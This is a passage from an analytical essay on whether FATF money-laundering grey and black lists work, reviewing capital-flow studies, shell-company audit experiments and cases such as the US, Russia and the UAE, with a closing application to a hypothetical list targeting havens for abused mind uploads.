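Twatchai wanted new laws by January, before the FATF's review in February. Groups representing traders, manufacturers and capital-market firms joined the campaign, and the coalition planned to take its case to the prime minister, Yingluck Shinawatra. Thailand passed two bills amending its laws on money laundering and terrorism, and the FATF recognised the progress at its February meeting, according to *Thailand being removed from the FTAF "grey list"*, a note by the law firm Price Sanond. Thailand left the list in June 2013.

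Nearly every step in Morse's theory appears in this story, and Twatchai, a banker, described most of them at the time. But he was campaigning for a law, which gave him a reason to make the situation sound bad. He offered no figures, and the trouble with the credit cards was only a prediction.

Morse tracked foreign bank lending to the Philippines. Lending barely changed when the FATF put the country on the grey list in October 2010, but it fell steeply after the FATF later threatened to move the country to a higher list. It also became much more expensive for Filipinos working abroad to send home the money that the Philippine economy partly depends on. The firms that handle these transfers became important advocates of reform. The Philippines left the list in the same month as Thailand.

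In both countries, the first listing seems to have mattered less than the next, more severe step. Thailand spent two years on the grey list without passing the laws, then passed them within about a year of its downgrade. If this pattern is typical, the grey list gets much of its force from the FATF's readiness to escalate, and any similar list would soon lose force if the body behind it never carried out its threats.

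Bankers may lobby even before a country is listed. BIIA's *Philippines likely to be included in global AML watchlist* reports that Cezar Consing, president of the Bankers Association of the Philippines, warned that weak controls and strict bank secrecy could isolate local banks from the global financial system. Foreign banks had not yet reacted to any listing, so he was lobbying because he expected harm. This fits a theory based on fear as well as it fits one based on actual losses.

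### Whether money really moves away

Actual losses should show up in the statistics. Several early studies, mostly using annual data, found little effect. Four later ones found a cost.

Morse studied foreign bank lending to 39 countries between 2010 and 2015, ten of which the FATF had listed. She found that listing reduced lending by about 15 or 16 per cent, according to a summary in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold 2021). Ten listed countries is a small sample, and other researchers with a fuller record of the listings later failed to reproduce the result.

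Matthew Collin, Samantha Cook and Kimmo Soramaki (2016) used monthly counts of customer payments between all the countries connected to SWIFT from 2004 to 2014. As Kida and Paetzold report, the number of payments that the rest of the world sent to a country fell by 7 to 10 per cent after the FATF listed it. Payments in the other direction showed no consistent change, and neither did payments between two listed countries.

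This pattern fits market enforcement rather well. If a listed country's economy were simply doing badly, its people would probably buy less from abroad, and outgoing payments would fall too. Banks in two listed countries also have less reason to avoid each other. However, the study counted payments but did not add up their value, so it does not show how much less money was sent.

Kida and Paetzold, writing for the International Monetary Fund, studied capital inflows, which include foreigners' direct investment in companies, purchases of shares and bonds, and loans. Their main estimates use 81 countries, most of them emerging or developing, of which the FATF had listed 28. The effect of listing is hard to isolate because many other things move capital, from American interest rates to a country's credit rating, and some of them may also be correlated with listing. Counting variations and combinations,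 Kida and Paetzold had 2,842 possible control variables.

They chose among these with a machine-learning method called double-selection lasso. It picks the variables that best predict capital inflows and those that best predict listing, then estimates the effect of listing while holding both sets constant. Inflows were lower by 7.6 per cent of GDP around the time of listing, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4.6 to 10.5. In the financial crisis of 2008, only one in four emerging economies had a larger quarterly fall in inflows.

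Lagarda and Verastegui had more recent data, covering 86 countries, 45 of them listed at some point between 2000 and 2024. They used two methods. The first also relies on machine learning to choose the controls, and in outline its equation is:

inflow as a share of GDP = the country's usual level + world conditions in that quarter + δ × listing + controls

"Listing" is 1 in the few quarters around the FATF's announcement and 0 otherwise, so δ (delta) is the average change in inflows around a listing. The estimate is roughly −1.8 to −2.6 per cent of GDP, depending on the technique and on whether it covers bank payments or all capital.

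Lagarda and Verastegui's second method tests for a sudden break in a country's inflows when it is listed. They fitted one straight line to the inflows in the four quarters before listing and another to the quarters from listing onwards, then measured the gap between the lines at the listing date. The average gap was about 1.25 per cent of GDP for bank payments and 1.4 per cent for capital. To see whether chance could produce such gaps, they repeated the test 500 times with the listing dates moved to other quarters in which the FATF had issued statements. The false dates gave gaps close to zero.

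The gap is smaller than the average change, which would make sense if some banks and investors see a listing coming and leave early. But there is still a gap, which suggests that publication itself has an effect, as it would if banks update their software that day.

The losses were also larger where Morse's second condition holds more strongly. Capital inflows fell by 2.6 per cent of GDP in countries that trade heavily and by 2.1 per cent in those that trade less. They fell by 2.5 per cent of GDP in emerging and developing economies and by 1.2 per cent in advanced economies, though the estimate for advanced economies was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

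Lagarda and Verastegui's evidence on money leaving the country is less convincing. Their text says outgoing bank payments rose at the listing date, but their table shows a fall, and neither result is statistically significant.

### The loss in dollars

The "7.6 percent of GDP" in Kida and Paetzold's summary is a share of *quarterly* GDP, as their data section explains, though most readers will take it to mean a year's GDP. Lagarda and Verastegui use the same measure. An economy that produces $100 billion a year produces about $25 billion in a quarter, so the estimate means that flows fall by $1.9 billion in each affected quarter, not $7.6 billion.

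| Estimate | Fall, as a share of quarterly GDP | Loss in one quarter | Loss if the fall lasted a full year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kida and Paetzold, all capital | 7.6% | $1.9 billion | $7.6 billion |
| Lagarda and Verastegui, all capital, average around listing | 2.3–2.6% | $570–640 million | $2.3–2.6 billion |
| Lagarda and Verastegui, bank payments, average around listing | 1.8–2.1% | $440–530 million | $1.8–2.1 billion |
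| Lagarda and Verastegui, all capital, gap at listing date | 1.4% | $360 million | $1.4 billion |
| Lagarda and Verastegui, bank payments, gap at listing date | 1.25% | $310 million | $1.25 billion |

The rows overlap, so adding them up would count some amounts twice. Lagarda and Verastegui give an overall range of 1.3 to 2.6 per cent of quarterly GDP, or $325 million to $650 million a quarter.

The last column shows that the mistaken reading of Kida and Paetzold gives the right annual total if the fall lasts exactly four quarters, but their evidence on how long it lasts conflicts. Their estimate is an average over seven quarters, from three before the listing to three after. Taken literally, that implies a total of $13 billion. Their chart points to a much smaller total, because inflows drop sharply at the time of listing and then bounce back. But a short drop should look smaller when averaged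 over a longer period, and their estimate instead grows from 4.8 per cent over three quarters to 8.2 per cent over nine. They accept that the longer periods may be picking up other influences. It is safer to use the quarterly figure and leave the annual total open.

The newer estimates are about a third of the size of the older ones and are probably more accurate. A likely reason for the difference is that Lagarda and Verastegui set out to remove worldwide changes quarter by quarter, while Kida and Paetzold did so only year by year, with some global variables added. The FATF named 20 countries at once in February 2010, when capital flows were still recovering from the financial crisis, so anything else that happened to the world economy that quarter could be mistaken for an effect of listing. The mix of countries does not explain the difference, since Lagarda and Verastegui's figure for emerging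 and developing economies alone is only 2.5 per cent. It is unclear, though, why some of the newer study's regressions find a separate effect of American interest rates, which are the same for every country in a given quarter and should have been removed with the other worldwide changes.

Lagarda and Verastegui also give annual losses of 0.6 to 0.8 per cent of GDP in their first set of estimates. These figures spread the loss over all the years in the data for every country that was ever listed, including years when it was not listed, so they do not measure the cost of a year on the list.

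When a country leaves the list, capital inflows recover only 40 to 70 per cent of the earlier fall. In the $100 billion economy, they drop by $360 million a quarter at listing and regain about $210 million at removal. Lagarda and Verastegui think that banks are slow to rebuild relationships they have closed, which is plausible, because setting up an account for a foreign bank costs money and the profit may be small.

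The range of 40 to 70 per cent is too narrow. Given the margin of error on the capital figure, the true rebound could be anything from almost nothing to a full recovery. Some of the recovery may also come before a country's removal from the list and so not count. For example, an investor who read in June 2026 that Monaco had substantially completed its plan had no need to wait for its removal in October.

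### Lost money and crime

None of the four studies measures whether crime fell. Lagarda and Verastegui say their data cannot separate lawful transactions from criminal ones. They add that a good part of the loss must fall on lawful business, since the flows they measure are ordinary trade and investment. A country could lose $500 million a quarter in lawful investment while its money launderers laundered as much as before.

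Launderers could also switch to cryptocurrency or informal money transfer. Lagarda and Verastegui's data leave out both, so money that moved to those channels would appear to have stopped coming. Kida and Paetzold tried to check for this using the "errors and omissions" line in national accounts, which records money that statisticians know is missing but cannot trace. It rose around the time of listing, but too little to explain the fall in inflows. Most of the money therefore did stay away, but we can't tell from this whether it belonged to launderers.

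Morse has looked for an effect on terrorism, where researchers can count attacks. She found that countries that adopt a comprehensive law on terrorist financing go on to have fewer attacks and deaths. She does not claim that the law is the cause, because a government worried enough to pass one is probably also doing other things against terrorism. She says there is no good data for even that comparison on money laundering.

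## The view that the lists work by fear and produce compliance on paper

Listed countries do change their laws, and Morse's explanation is that banks and investors hurt them financially until they do. The political scientists Case-Ruchala and Nance looked for evidence of that harm in *FATF blacklists don't work the way you think they do* (2020) and could not find it. They published a fuller version in 2024. They concluded that governments comply because they *believe* a listing will hurt them, and that much of what governments do in response is for show. They call this a "rational myth".

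### What a rational myth is

The term comes from a 1977 article by the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan, who wanted to explain why organisations keep procedures that do little for their actual work. They argued that an organisation survives partly by looking well run, so it adopts the procedures that its customers, funders and regulators expect of a well-run organisation.

Such a procedure is "rational" because it looks like a technical means to an end, and a "myth" because people take it on trust that it works. A factory might set up a safety committee that satisfies its insurer, but never compare the number of accidents before and after. Meyer and Rowan expected organisations to keep such procedures separate from their daily work and to avoid measuring the results closely.

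A myth can still have real effects. Case-Ruchala and Nance compare the FATF with OPEC, the group of oil-exporting countries. The political scientist Jeff Colgan found that OPEC cannot set the world oil price, but its members and the countries that buy their oil often act as if it could, which gives the members influence.

In their account, something similar happens at every level of the fight against money laundering. The FATF publishes its lists without tracking their deeper impact. Governments pass laws without making sure that banks apply them, and banks write new procedures without checking whether these change anything. Governments also hire consultants to prepare for evaluations. One official compared the prospect of a listing to "a gun to the head". This activity makes the lists look powerful, so the next government fears them too.

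The theory combines two claims, that a listing does little financial harm and that the reforms it prompts change little in practice. Either could be true without the other.

### Morse's test with more countries

Morse measured cross-border bank liabilities, a stock of money that consists mostly of deposits and debt securities. She had data on 47 countries that the FATF listed between 2010 and 2015 and 88 that it did not. She also wanted to hold constant seven other things that might move the money, such as inflation, growth and debt, but figures for these were often missing. Her analysis left out every quarter in which even one was missing. That cut 3,288 country-quarters to 656, from ten listed countries and 39 unlisted ones. (The IMF researchers who summarised Morse's study gave 39 as the total number of countries, which seems to be a slip.)

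Case-Ruchala and Nance (2024) reproduced her result and then varied the test. The outcome is measured as a logarithm, so a coefficient of *b* means a proportional change of e^*b* − 1. A coefficient of −0.157, for example, means a fall of 14.5 per cent. The table converts the article's coefficients and standard errors in this way.

| Test | Country-quarters | Coefficient | Change in bank liabilities | 95 per cent range |
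|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morse's countries, with her controls | 656 | −0.157 | −14.5% | −22% to −7% |
| Morse's countries, no controls | 656 | −0.148 | −13.8% | −21% to −6% |
| All countries, no controls | 2,680 | −0.029 | −2.9% | −6% to +1% |
| Most countries, missing figures filled in | 2,500 | +0.047 | +4.8% | −1% to +11% |

Dropping the controls barely changes the result if the countries stay the same. Adding the other 37 listed countries shrinks the effect by four-fifths and makes it statistically insignificant. Morse's result therefore depends on which ten countries happened to have complete data. The effect was also suspiciously large, since the median country's bank liabilities fell by only about 10 per cent in the financial crisis of 2007–09.

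For the last row, they used multiple imputation. The software fills in each missing figure with several plausible estimates, runs the analysis on each completed dataset and combines the results. They left out 11 countries that had too few figures to estimate from.

This is good evidence that listing does not typically reduce a country's bank liabilities by 14.5 per cent. It does not rule out a smaller fall, because the range for the full sample includes a fall of 6 per cent. Controls that made no difference in ten countries might also matter in the other 37, and imputation is least reliable for the countries that publish the least data.

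### Other kinds of money, and a newer method

Bank liabilities don't capture every way investors might react, so the two authors also looked at purchases of shares and bonds, foreign direct investment and World Bank aid. They found no significant fall in purchases by foreigners or in direct investment. Aid fell in one version of the test but not in the others. In two versions, less money left the country to buy foreign shares and bonds after a listing, which is the opposite of capital flight.

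They also tried a newer statistical method. Morse's approach compares listed countries with unlisted ones while allowing for each country's usual level and for changes over time. When the FATF lists countries at different times, this approach can give wrong estimates, because a country that has been on the list for years may be used as a comparison for one that has just joined. The newer method groups countries by the date of their listing, compares each group only with countries that were never listed, and averages the results. When they applied it to data from 2000 to 2020, they found no significant effect on any of the flows.

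For quarterly bank liabilities, though, the 95 per cent range runs from a fall of about 35 per cent to a rise of about 26 per cent, and Morse's estimate lies well inside it. The newer, better method is therefore too imprecise to contradict her, and the test that does contradict her uses the cruder method that the paper criticises. The newer method also treats a country as permanently listed once it is first listed, so its overall averages include years when some countries were already off the list. The paper acknowledges that many of the groups are small, and claims only that a systematic effect is hard to demonstrate.

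### Why a bank might ignore the list

To find out how banks choose their clients, the authors held seven interviews, mostly with people at firms that help banks check customers. One of these firms, LexisNexis, advertises more than five million profiles of people and companies, which it updates daily. In one interview, a user traced the exiled dictator of Gambia, Yahya Jammeh, through a chain of business relationships to a house in Maryland. A bank that can do this learns little more about a client from seeing the client's country on a list.

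The FATF's lists also compete with many others. The United States, the European Union and the United Nations all publish lists, which often differ because some deal with sanctions and others with corruption or human rights. A compliance officer told other researchers that his bank's index of lists ran to 35 pages with twelve lists on each, or about 420 in total. Employees of the screening firms said their software gives the FATF's lists little weight.

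The paper's last piece of evidence is a questionnaire that banks use to assess one another, written by the Wolfsberg Group, an association of thirteen global banks. Nine of its 107 questions mention the FATF, but none is about the lists. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a New York bank already knows which country a Nepalese bank is in and can look up Nepal's status without asking.

The interviews make it doubtful that a large bank would drop a big, well-documented client because of a grey-listing. They are less informative about small accounts in small countries, where a bank may not think it worthwhile to examine each client closely and a crude signal about the whole country could matter most. Seven interviews are also too few to settle how banks behave, and people who sell detailed client data have some reason to think poorly of country lists.

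### Asking for an anonymous company

A shell company has no real business but can hold bank accounts and property. If nobody can find out who owns it, people can easily hide money in it. *Global Shell Games* (Sharman 2014) cites an international review of 213 large corruption cases, 150 of which involved shell companies or, more rarely, trusts that helped hide $56.4 billion. Since 2003, the FATF's standards have required governments to be able to find the real owners quickly.

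Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested whether formation agents, the businesses that set up these companies, follow the rule. In 2010 and 2011, they and their assistants posed as 21 consultants of different nationalities and sent thousands of emails to agents around the world. Each email asked what a company would cost and what identity documents the agent needed. The researchers assigned the emails at random, so any difference between the replies to risky and harmless customers should come from the customer's profile.

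Findley, Gullo and colleagues (2022) report in *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* that, of 7,146 approaches, 4,365 got no answer, 747 met with a refusal, and 1,418 led to an offer that required photo identification. In the remaining 616 cases, or 22 per cent of the replies, the agent offered a company without asking for any identification.

To compare countries, the researchers calculated how many agents a customer would have to approach, on average, to get one such offer. They called this the "Dodgy Shopping Count". A higher count means anonymous companies are harder to get.

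| Where the agents were | Approaches needed for one anonymous company |
|---|---|
| Offshore financial centres | More than 25 |
| Developing countries | 12 |
| Rich countries (OECD members) | About 10 |

Rich countries, including the FATF's founders, did worst. American agents ignored 78 per cent of the emails, probably because many of them deal only with domestic customers. But of the 660 who answered, 274 (42 per cent) asked for no identification, compared with 16 per cent of those who answered elsewhere.

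Sharman reports that agents also treated obviously dangerous customers much like harmless ones, though they were warier of hints of terrorist financing. According to *Results from the First International Field Experiment on Corporate Transparency* (2014), offering to pay extra made agents less likely to follow the rules. Mentioning terrorism or the American tax authority made them less likely to offer an anonymous company, but also less likely to properly request documents, which suggests that some agents protected themselves by not replying.

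### Whether stricter laws made a difference

The researchers repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021, after a decade in which many countries had tightened their rules on ownership. The results showed no clear improvement. The share of approaches that produced an anonymous company rose from 8.7 to 10 per cent. The share in which agents asked for certified identification fell from 9.7 to 5.6 per cent. Refusals also rose, from 10.5 to 14.5 per cent, so some agents may have become more careful. The two rounds used different pools of agents, and Findley and colleagues draw only a tentative conclusion.

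Public registers of company owners, a popular reform of that decade, show how a law can exist mostly on paper. Britain and the EU championed these registers, which required companies to name their real owners but required nobody to prove that an entry was true. Findley and colleagues found entries in the British register for a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in Heaven, and a Mr XXXXXX.

The FATF's own ratings were a poor guide to what agents did. *Anonymous shell companies* (Allred, Findley and colleagues, 2017) compared the behaviour of 1,639 agents with their countries' ratings on three recommendations. Ratings on the two about checking customers predicted almost nothing. Ratings on the third, about ownership information, did predict behaviour, but accounted for less than 4 per cent of the variation.

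These were ratings of laws, from before the FATF began to rate effectiveness in 2013. They also hardly varied. Of the 162 countries rated on the recommendation that covers formation agents, 114 had the lowest possible mark and none had the highest, so the ratings are a poor guide to which countries do better. When Findley and colleagues used a more detailed index of national laws instead, it accounted for 17 per cent of the variation in agents' behaviour. That is modest, but more than one would expect if laws were purely for show.

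The good performance of the offshore centres also counts against the view that compliance is only on paper. Several of these places were on the FATF's first list in 2000, and rich countries spent the following decade pressing them to reform. By 2010, their agents were the most likely to follow the rules. Allred and colleagues also found that agents in tax havens responded when an email mentioned the international rules, while agents elsewhere mostly did not. Findley and colleagues think outside pressure was probably largely responsible. If so, sustained pressure can change how agents handle emails, as well as the laws themselves.

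### Asking for a bank account

Case-Ruchala and Nance cite the early experiments as evidence about banks, but the emails in those experiments went to formation agents. Findley, Nielson and Sharman later tested banks directly in *Banking bad?* (2024). They set up a dozen real shell companies and sent more than 15,000 emails to 5,000 banks asking for accounts in the companies' names, varying the company's risk and how much money it expected to bring in. The locations included the British Virgin Islands and the Seychelles, to suggest a tax haven, and Papua New Guinea and Bangladesh, to suggest corruption, according to ICIJ's *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021).

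Banks treated risky companies almost the same as safe ones and, more surprisingly, were no keener on richer ones. In the description of their data, *Replication Data for: Banking Bad?*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman call banks "moderately responsive to risk" but add that the effects were small. They suggest that bank employees mostly follow routines rather than weigh up each customer.

This is a problem for any theory in which banks carefully balance expected fines against profits, but less of one for Morse's conclusion. A bank that follows its routines without thinking would still react to a listing if its routine included checking the FATF's list. The experiment did not test this, because none of those four places was on a FATF list at the time. It also concerned ordinary company accounts, and banks probably look harder at a foreign bank that wants a correspondent account.

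The result does, however, support the claim that the lists produce compliance on paper. The FATF's standards depend on banks giving risky customers more attention, and these banks barely did. Findley and colleagues quote the FATF's president, Marcus Pleyer, who complained in 2021 that most supervisors and compliance officers "take a basic tick-box approach". Two years earlier, the FATF's executive secretary, David Lewis, had spoken of "a 100% failure rate" in the preventive measures that it expects of banks.

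### Countries that come back

The experiments covered both listed and unlisted countries, so they show that compliance is weak in general, but not that listing produces compliance only on paper. Testing that claim requires looking at what happened to the listed countries.

The lawyer Nkechikwu Azinge-Egbiri found that governments in sub-Saharan Africa present themselves to the FATF as compliant while doing little about illicit money. According to Lagarda and Verastegui's summary of a later study, Azinge-Egbiri and two colleagues argued that listing can trap developing countries in cycles of superficial compliance at a real economic cost. That supports only half of the rational-myth theory, because a pure myth would have no real cost.

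Repeat listings also support this view. Lagarda and Verastegui's table of countries the FATF has listed since 2000, combined with the current lists, shows that about 50 countries left between 2010 and 2018 and that the FATF has since relisted about 30 of them. Each of the relisted countries had persuaded the FATF that it had finished its plan. One of them, Myanmar, left in 2016 and is now on the black list.

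Some of these countries had probably passed laws they never used. But the FATF also raised its standards in the meantime, above all by rating results from 2013 onwards, so a country could have kept every reform it made and still failed its next evaluation. The repeat listings show that completing a plan does not fix a country's defences for good, but it is unclear from them how many of the original reforms were a sham.

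### Why the studies of lost money disagree

In 2024, Case-Ruchala and Nance reported no systematic effect, but in 2026 Lagarda and Verastegui found a clear fall in capital inflows. Their findings could differ for at least three reasons.

One study measured bank liabilities, which are the total owed at a given time, and the other measured capital inflows, which are the money arriving over a period. Suppose a country with a GDP of $100 billion loses $360 million of inflows a quarter, and foreigners hold $40 billion in its banks (an invented figure). Even if the whole loss fell on the banks and lasted a year, their liabilities to foreigners would be only 3.6 per cent lower than without the loss. That is close to the 2.9 per cent fall in the full-sample test, which was not statistically significant. The two results may therefore be compatible.

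The studies looked at different periods. Lagarda and Verastegui concentrated on the few quarters around each listing, where a sharp fall followed by a recovery would show up. The same fall would look smaller in a test that averages over a listing of three or four years. A simple before-and-after comparison would also understate the loss if some money left before the formal listing. There is some sign that this happened, because Lagarda and Verastegui found a slightly larger fall in inflows when they measured it at the first public announcement than at the formal listing.

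**They handled other influences differently.** Lagarda and Verastegui do not find a significant effect either when they control only for country and quarter. When they add American financial conditions, the estimated effect on capital inflows is about 0.5 per cent of quarterly GDP. It rises to 1.5 per cent with the real exchange rate and to as much as 2.6 per cent with credit ratings and other variables. They think the controls reveal an effect that other events had hidden. A sceptic would again point out that American interest rates should make no difference in a test that already controls for each quarter.

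Adding controls can also change the sample, which was the problem with Morse's test. Lagarda and Verastegui say that significant results in their currency-trading data tend to appear in the smaller samples. This is less of a concern for their other data, where they got similar though noisier results using a common set of countries and years. They also ran a test with a more flexible machine-learning method on 12,846 country-quarters and still found a 2.3 per cent fall in capital inflows.

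Their table of "grey-listings" also includes the FATF's list of non-cooperative countries from 2000, a different and harsher instrument. This may matter little for the listings, since most of their data come from later years, but several removals from the old list fall in 2005 and 2006.

A listing seems more likely to cause a small loss than none. The best evidence is the drop at the date of publication, which did not appear when Lagarda and Verastegui tested false dates. They also found that banks in listed countries received payment messages from a narrower range of counterparties after the listing, which is consistent with some foreign banks pulling back. But the loss is probably far smaller than Morse's early estimate, and ministers who see a listing as a dire threat seem to exaggerate the danger.

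### What would settle it

A better study would use the monthly value of payments into every country, cover only the present lists, and show results with and without controls for the same set of countries. The researchers would publish their method before seeing the data. They would also need a fair comparison group, which the FATF's new rules may supply. They could compare middle-income non-members just below the $10 billion threshold for active review with similar countries just above it, although there will be few of them for years.

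Researchers could also test the banks directly by repeating the account experiment in the weeks before and after a FATF meeting. If banks became less willing to deal with companies from a newly listed country but not with companies from a similar country that stayed off the list, Morse's explanation would look much stronger.

Neither study would show whether governments respond to the loss or to the fear of it. One could test this by comparing listed countries that lost a lot of money in their first year with those that lost almost none. If both groups reformed at the same speed, fear would explain most of the reform, though it might be fear of something other than markets. Nauru complied after the FATF listed it, but it also faced an American embargo, and a government may fear the United States more than it fears compliance departments.

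### A new list would start without a reputation

If governments obey the FATF mainly because they believe in its power, a list of countries that shelter the abuse of uploads would be weak at first, however well designed. The FATF had the largest economies behind it from the start and had worked for over ten years before it published its first list. Even so, Case-Ruchala and Nance describe that list's results as mixed, with some countries complying, some complying partly and others not at all.

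The first few cases would therefore matter a great deal. If the new body began with the version of Hosta in which a ministry owns the servers, it would be targeting the worst abuser but also the one least likely to give in. If a year passed and nothing happened to Hosta, every other haven would learn that it could ignore the list. The body would have a better chance of an early success that others would notice if it started with a government that only likes the company's fees and has more to lose.

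Enforcement through belief has an advantage, because if Hosta closed the company out of fear, no importer would lose a bank account and no family would pay more to receive money from abroad. But frightened governments tend to take steps that outsiders can see. Hosta could pass an Upload Protection Act and require companies to register every copy they run, along with a declaration that the original person had consented. If nobody checked the declarations, the company could falsify them and keep its thousands of copies at work.

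The shell-company experiments suggest a cheap way to test whether Hosta's data centres comply in practice. Foreign evaluators could write to them, posing as a customer who has a brain file but no proof of consent, and count how many ask for proof.

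## The view that the lists punish weak states and spare strong ones

Critics think the FATF's lists punish weak states and spare strong ones, and that the FATF therefore has no right to the obedience it gets. For example, the FATF has never listed the United States, even though American agents in the shell-company experiments were more willing than most to sell an anonymous company. Haiti, which matters very little to world finance, has been on the grey list since 2021.

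Critics object first to who writes the rules. More than 160 countries and territories have to follow standards on which they have no vote, and refusing to join is itself grounds for a review. Countries without a vote fill most of the places on the lists, while centres such as New York and London, which handle far more money, both legal and illicit, stay off them. Critics also say that a listing does more damage to a poor country, because its banks bring in so little revenue that foreign banks can drop them at little loss.

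### Who gets listed

None of the 21 countries and territories now on the two lists is a member of the FATF, though the British Virgin Islands is a territory of one, the United Kingdom. Members make up almost a fifth of the 200 or so jurisdictions that follow the standards. If the FATF drew names at random, about four of the 21 would be members, and the chance of drawing none would be about 1 in 100.

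That doesn't prove bias, because most members are rich countries with well-staffed police forces and courts, and they ought to do better in evaluations. Members have been listed too. Türkiye was on the grey list until June 2024 (Financial Institutions News, 2024) and South Africa until October 2025, but no G7 country has ever been on a list.

The FATF has started to give non-members more chances to speak. Nigeria and Jamaica joined Kenya as guests at its meetings in October 2025, according to the FATF (2025), although Kenya was on the grey list at the time. In June 2026 the FATF held the first meeting of a Global Strategy Group, in which the heads of the regional bodies advise its president. The FATF describes this group as consultative, and the FATF's members still make the decisions.

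### The United States

Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act in January 2021, over President Trump's veto, to stop people hiding behind anonymous companies. Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* (2026) recounts that from January 2024 companies had to tell FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crimes office, who owned them. The FATF then raised the United States' rating for its laws on company ownership from the lowest mark to the second highest, according to its *United States' progress in strengthening measures to tackle money laundering* (2024). JD Supra reported that the act was part of the reason.

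The Treasury then reversed most of this by exempting American companies and American owners in March 2025. It made the exemption permanent in August 2026, and on the same day FinCEN announced that it would delete the information American owners had already submitted. Randall (2026), in *FinCEN rule "essentially dead" for U.S. firms, compliance experts warn*, puts the share of companies now exempt at 99.9 per cent.

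Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the change would relieve millions of law-abiding business owners of a burden without harming national security (Bramwell, *FinCEN Permanently Nixes Beneficial Ownership Reporting*, 2026). But *Corporate Transparency* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors at the Government Accountability Office, urged the Treasury to deal with the gaps that the exemption had left.

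The FATF published its new evaluation of the United States on 1 December 2026. *FATF US evaluation 2026* (Pycraft, 2026) quotes the main findings. The evaluators rated the country low on the supervision of lawyers, estate agents and similar businesses, and low on company ownership, where it got the same mark as in FATF's *United States' measures to combat money laundering and terrorist financing* (2016). The original ownership rule would have covered 32 million companies, but the narrowed one covers an estimated 11,667 foreign companies a year. The evaluators accepted that American investigators can find a company's real owners in complex cases, though often not quickly.

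None of this brings the United States close to the grey list. It goes into enhanced follow-up and has three years to act on a roadmap. On three of the four tests that send a country to the review group, it has plenty of room:

| Test | Sends a country to review | United States, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Poor ratings on the 40 recommendations | 15 or more | 10 |
| Outcomes rated low or moderate | 9 or more, at least two of them low | 2, both low |
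| Outcomes rated low | 6 or more | 2 |

The remaining test concerns six core recommendations, and company ownership isn't one of them.

According to the FATF's summaries, at least eight of the countries still on the grey list in June 2026 had action plans that required better rules or records on who owns companies. Kuwait, for instance, has to make its register of owners accurate and punish those who file false information. But the United States is preparing to delete most of its register. According to Pycraft, FinCEN had received about 15 million reports from American companies and has asked the National Archives for permission to dispose of them.

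There's no sign that the FATF bent its rules for the United States, its most powerful member. Kuwait was listed on its whole record, and the American record is good in nine areas out of eleven. The fault lies in the thresholds, which are based on the number of weaknesses, regardless of how much money flows through them. A low rating on company ownership counts the same for the United States as for Nauru. The size of a country's financial sector matters only later, when the FATF decides which countries to pursue first among those that failed.

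A delegation willing to quarrel with Washington could still nominate the United States for review. Backsliding after an evaluation is one of the permitted grounds, and deleting millions of ownership records seems to qualify. Before the report came out, Money Laundering Bulletin's *The US might deserve poor marks in FATF's fifth MER* raised the question of whether the American government would respond to criticism with "reform or bluster". The Treasury's press release in November began with the FATF's praise.

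### Russia

The FATF suspended Russia's membership in February 2023, a year after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Suspension shuts Russia out of the FATF's decisions but doesn't require banks to treat Russian customers differently. Ukraine has repeatedly called for blacklisting instead, which would restrict Russia's access to financial markets and make the war harder to pay for (AML Intelligence, 2025).

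In October 2024, FATF delegates discussed a Ukrainian proposal to list Russia, according to a Reuters report cited in O'Donoghue's *Russia avoids FATF's 'blacklist' despite Ukraine pressure*, but did not adopt it. They instead repeated an earlier warning that countries should watch for attempts to get round the measures against Russia, which Ukrinform's *Russia not added to FATF 'blacklist' again; membership remains suspended* quotes. Elisa de Anda, then the FATF's president, said the following February that the suspension of Russia's membership was unprecedented and unrelated to the listing process. The FATF confirmed the suspension in February and June 2026, and Newsroom America reported no change to the black list that October.

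De Anda had a point, because the black list is for countries with serious weaknesses in their defences against illicit finance, and invading another country isn't a criterion for listing. If the FATF had blacklisted Russia for the war, governments that already suspected that the list served Western foreign policy would have felt vindicated.

Ukraine's supporters can answer that Russia deserves a review on financial grounds alone, because so much effort goes into evading the sanctions on it. The plenary decides by consensus, and its members include China and India, which both trade heavily with Russia. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether delegates rejected the argument on its merits or as a favour to a trading partner.

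### The United Arab Emirates

The FATF put the United Arab Emirates on the grey list in March 2022, although the country is rich and Dubai is a major financial centre. This counts against the claim that such places always escape listing. The UAE's removal in February 2024 angered critics, who thought Dubai was still a haven for Russian fortunes and smuggled gold. That April the European Parliament blocked a proposal to take the UAE off the EU's list of high-risk countries, which usually follows the FATF's. The EU removed it in 2025. The UAE was not on either FATF list in October 2026.

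Côte d'Ivoire also took two years to get off the list and Monaco only slightly longer, so a stay of just under two years is not suspiciously short. But wealth probably helped, because a rich government can hire the inspectors and prosecutors that an action plan calls for, while Haiti has missed every deadline in five years. Even if the FATF held both countries to the same standard, the poorer one would stay on the list longer.

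### The damage to banking and trade

A longer stay on the lists matters more because the lists harm ordinary people. Researchers at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, found that the number of active correspondent banks fell by about a fifth between 2011 and 2018, while the value of payments rose. The Financial Stability Board, which co-ordinates financial regulation for the G20, tracked the same decline. By 2022 the worldwide fall had reached about 30 per cent, and in the South Pacific it was twice as steep. Morse (2019), in *International Financial Regulation and Disruptions to International Trade*, cites a 2015 World Bank survey in which 75 per cent of large global banks said they had withdrawn from some correspondent relationships. Small places in Africa, the Caribbean and the Pacific suffered most.

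The lists account for only part of this, since banks left unlisted countries too.

Losing a correspondent can cost an exporter the sale itself. Suppose a workshop in Nepal, which is on the grey list, agrees to sell $50,000 worth of carpets to a shop in Hamburg. The workshop doesn't want to weave the carpets and then find that the shop won't pay. The shop doesn't want to pay for carpets that never arrive. Banks can solve this with a letter of credit:

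1. The shop's bank promises in writing to pay the $50,000 once it receives proof that the carpets have been shipped.
2. It sends the letter to a bank in Nepal, which may add its own promise to pay if the German bank fails.
3. With the letter as security, the workshop borrows money for wool and wages.
4. It ships the carpets, hands over the documents and gets paid.

If no foreign bank will deal with the Nepali bank, the workshop has to trust the shop to pay and cover its own costs until the money arrives. A large exporter might manage this, but a small one may lose the order. According to Morse, banks support about a third of world trade with this kind of finance, and firms in poorer countries depend on it most.

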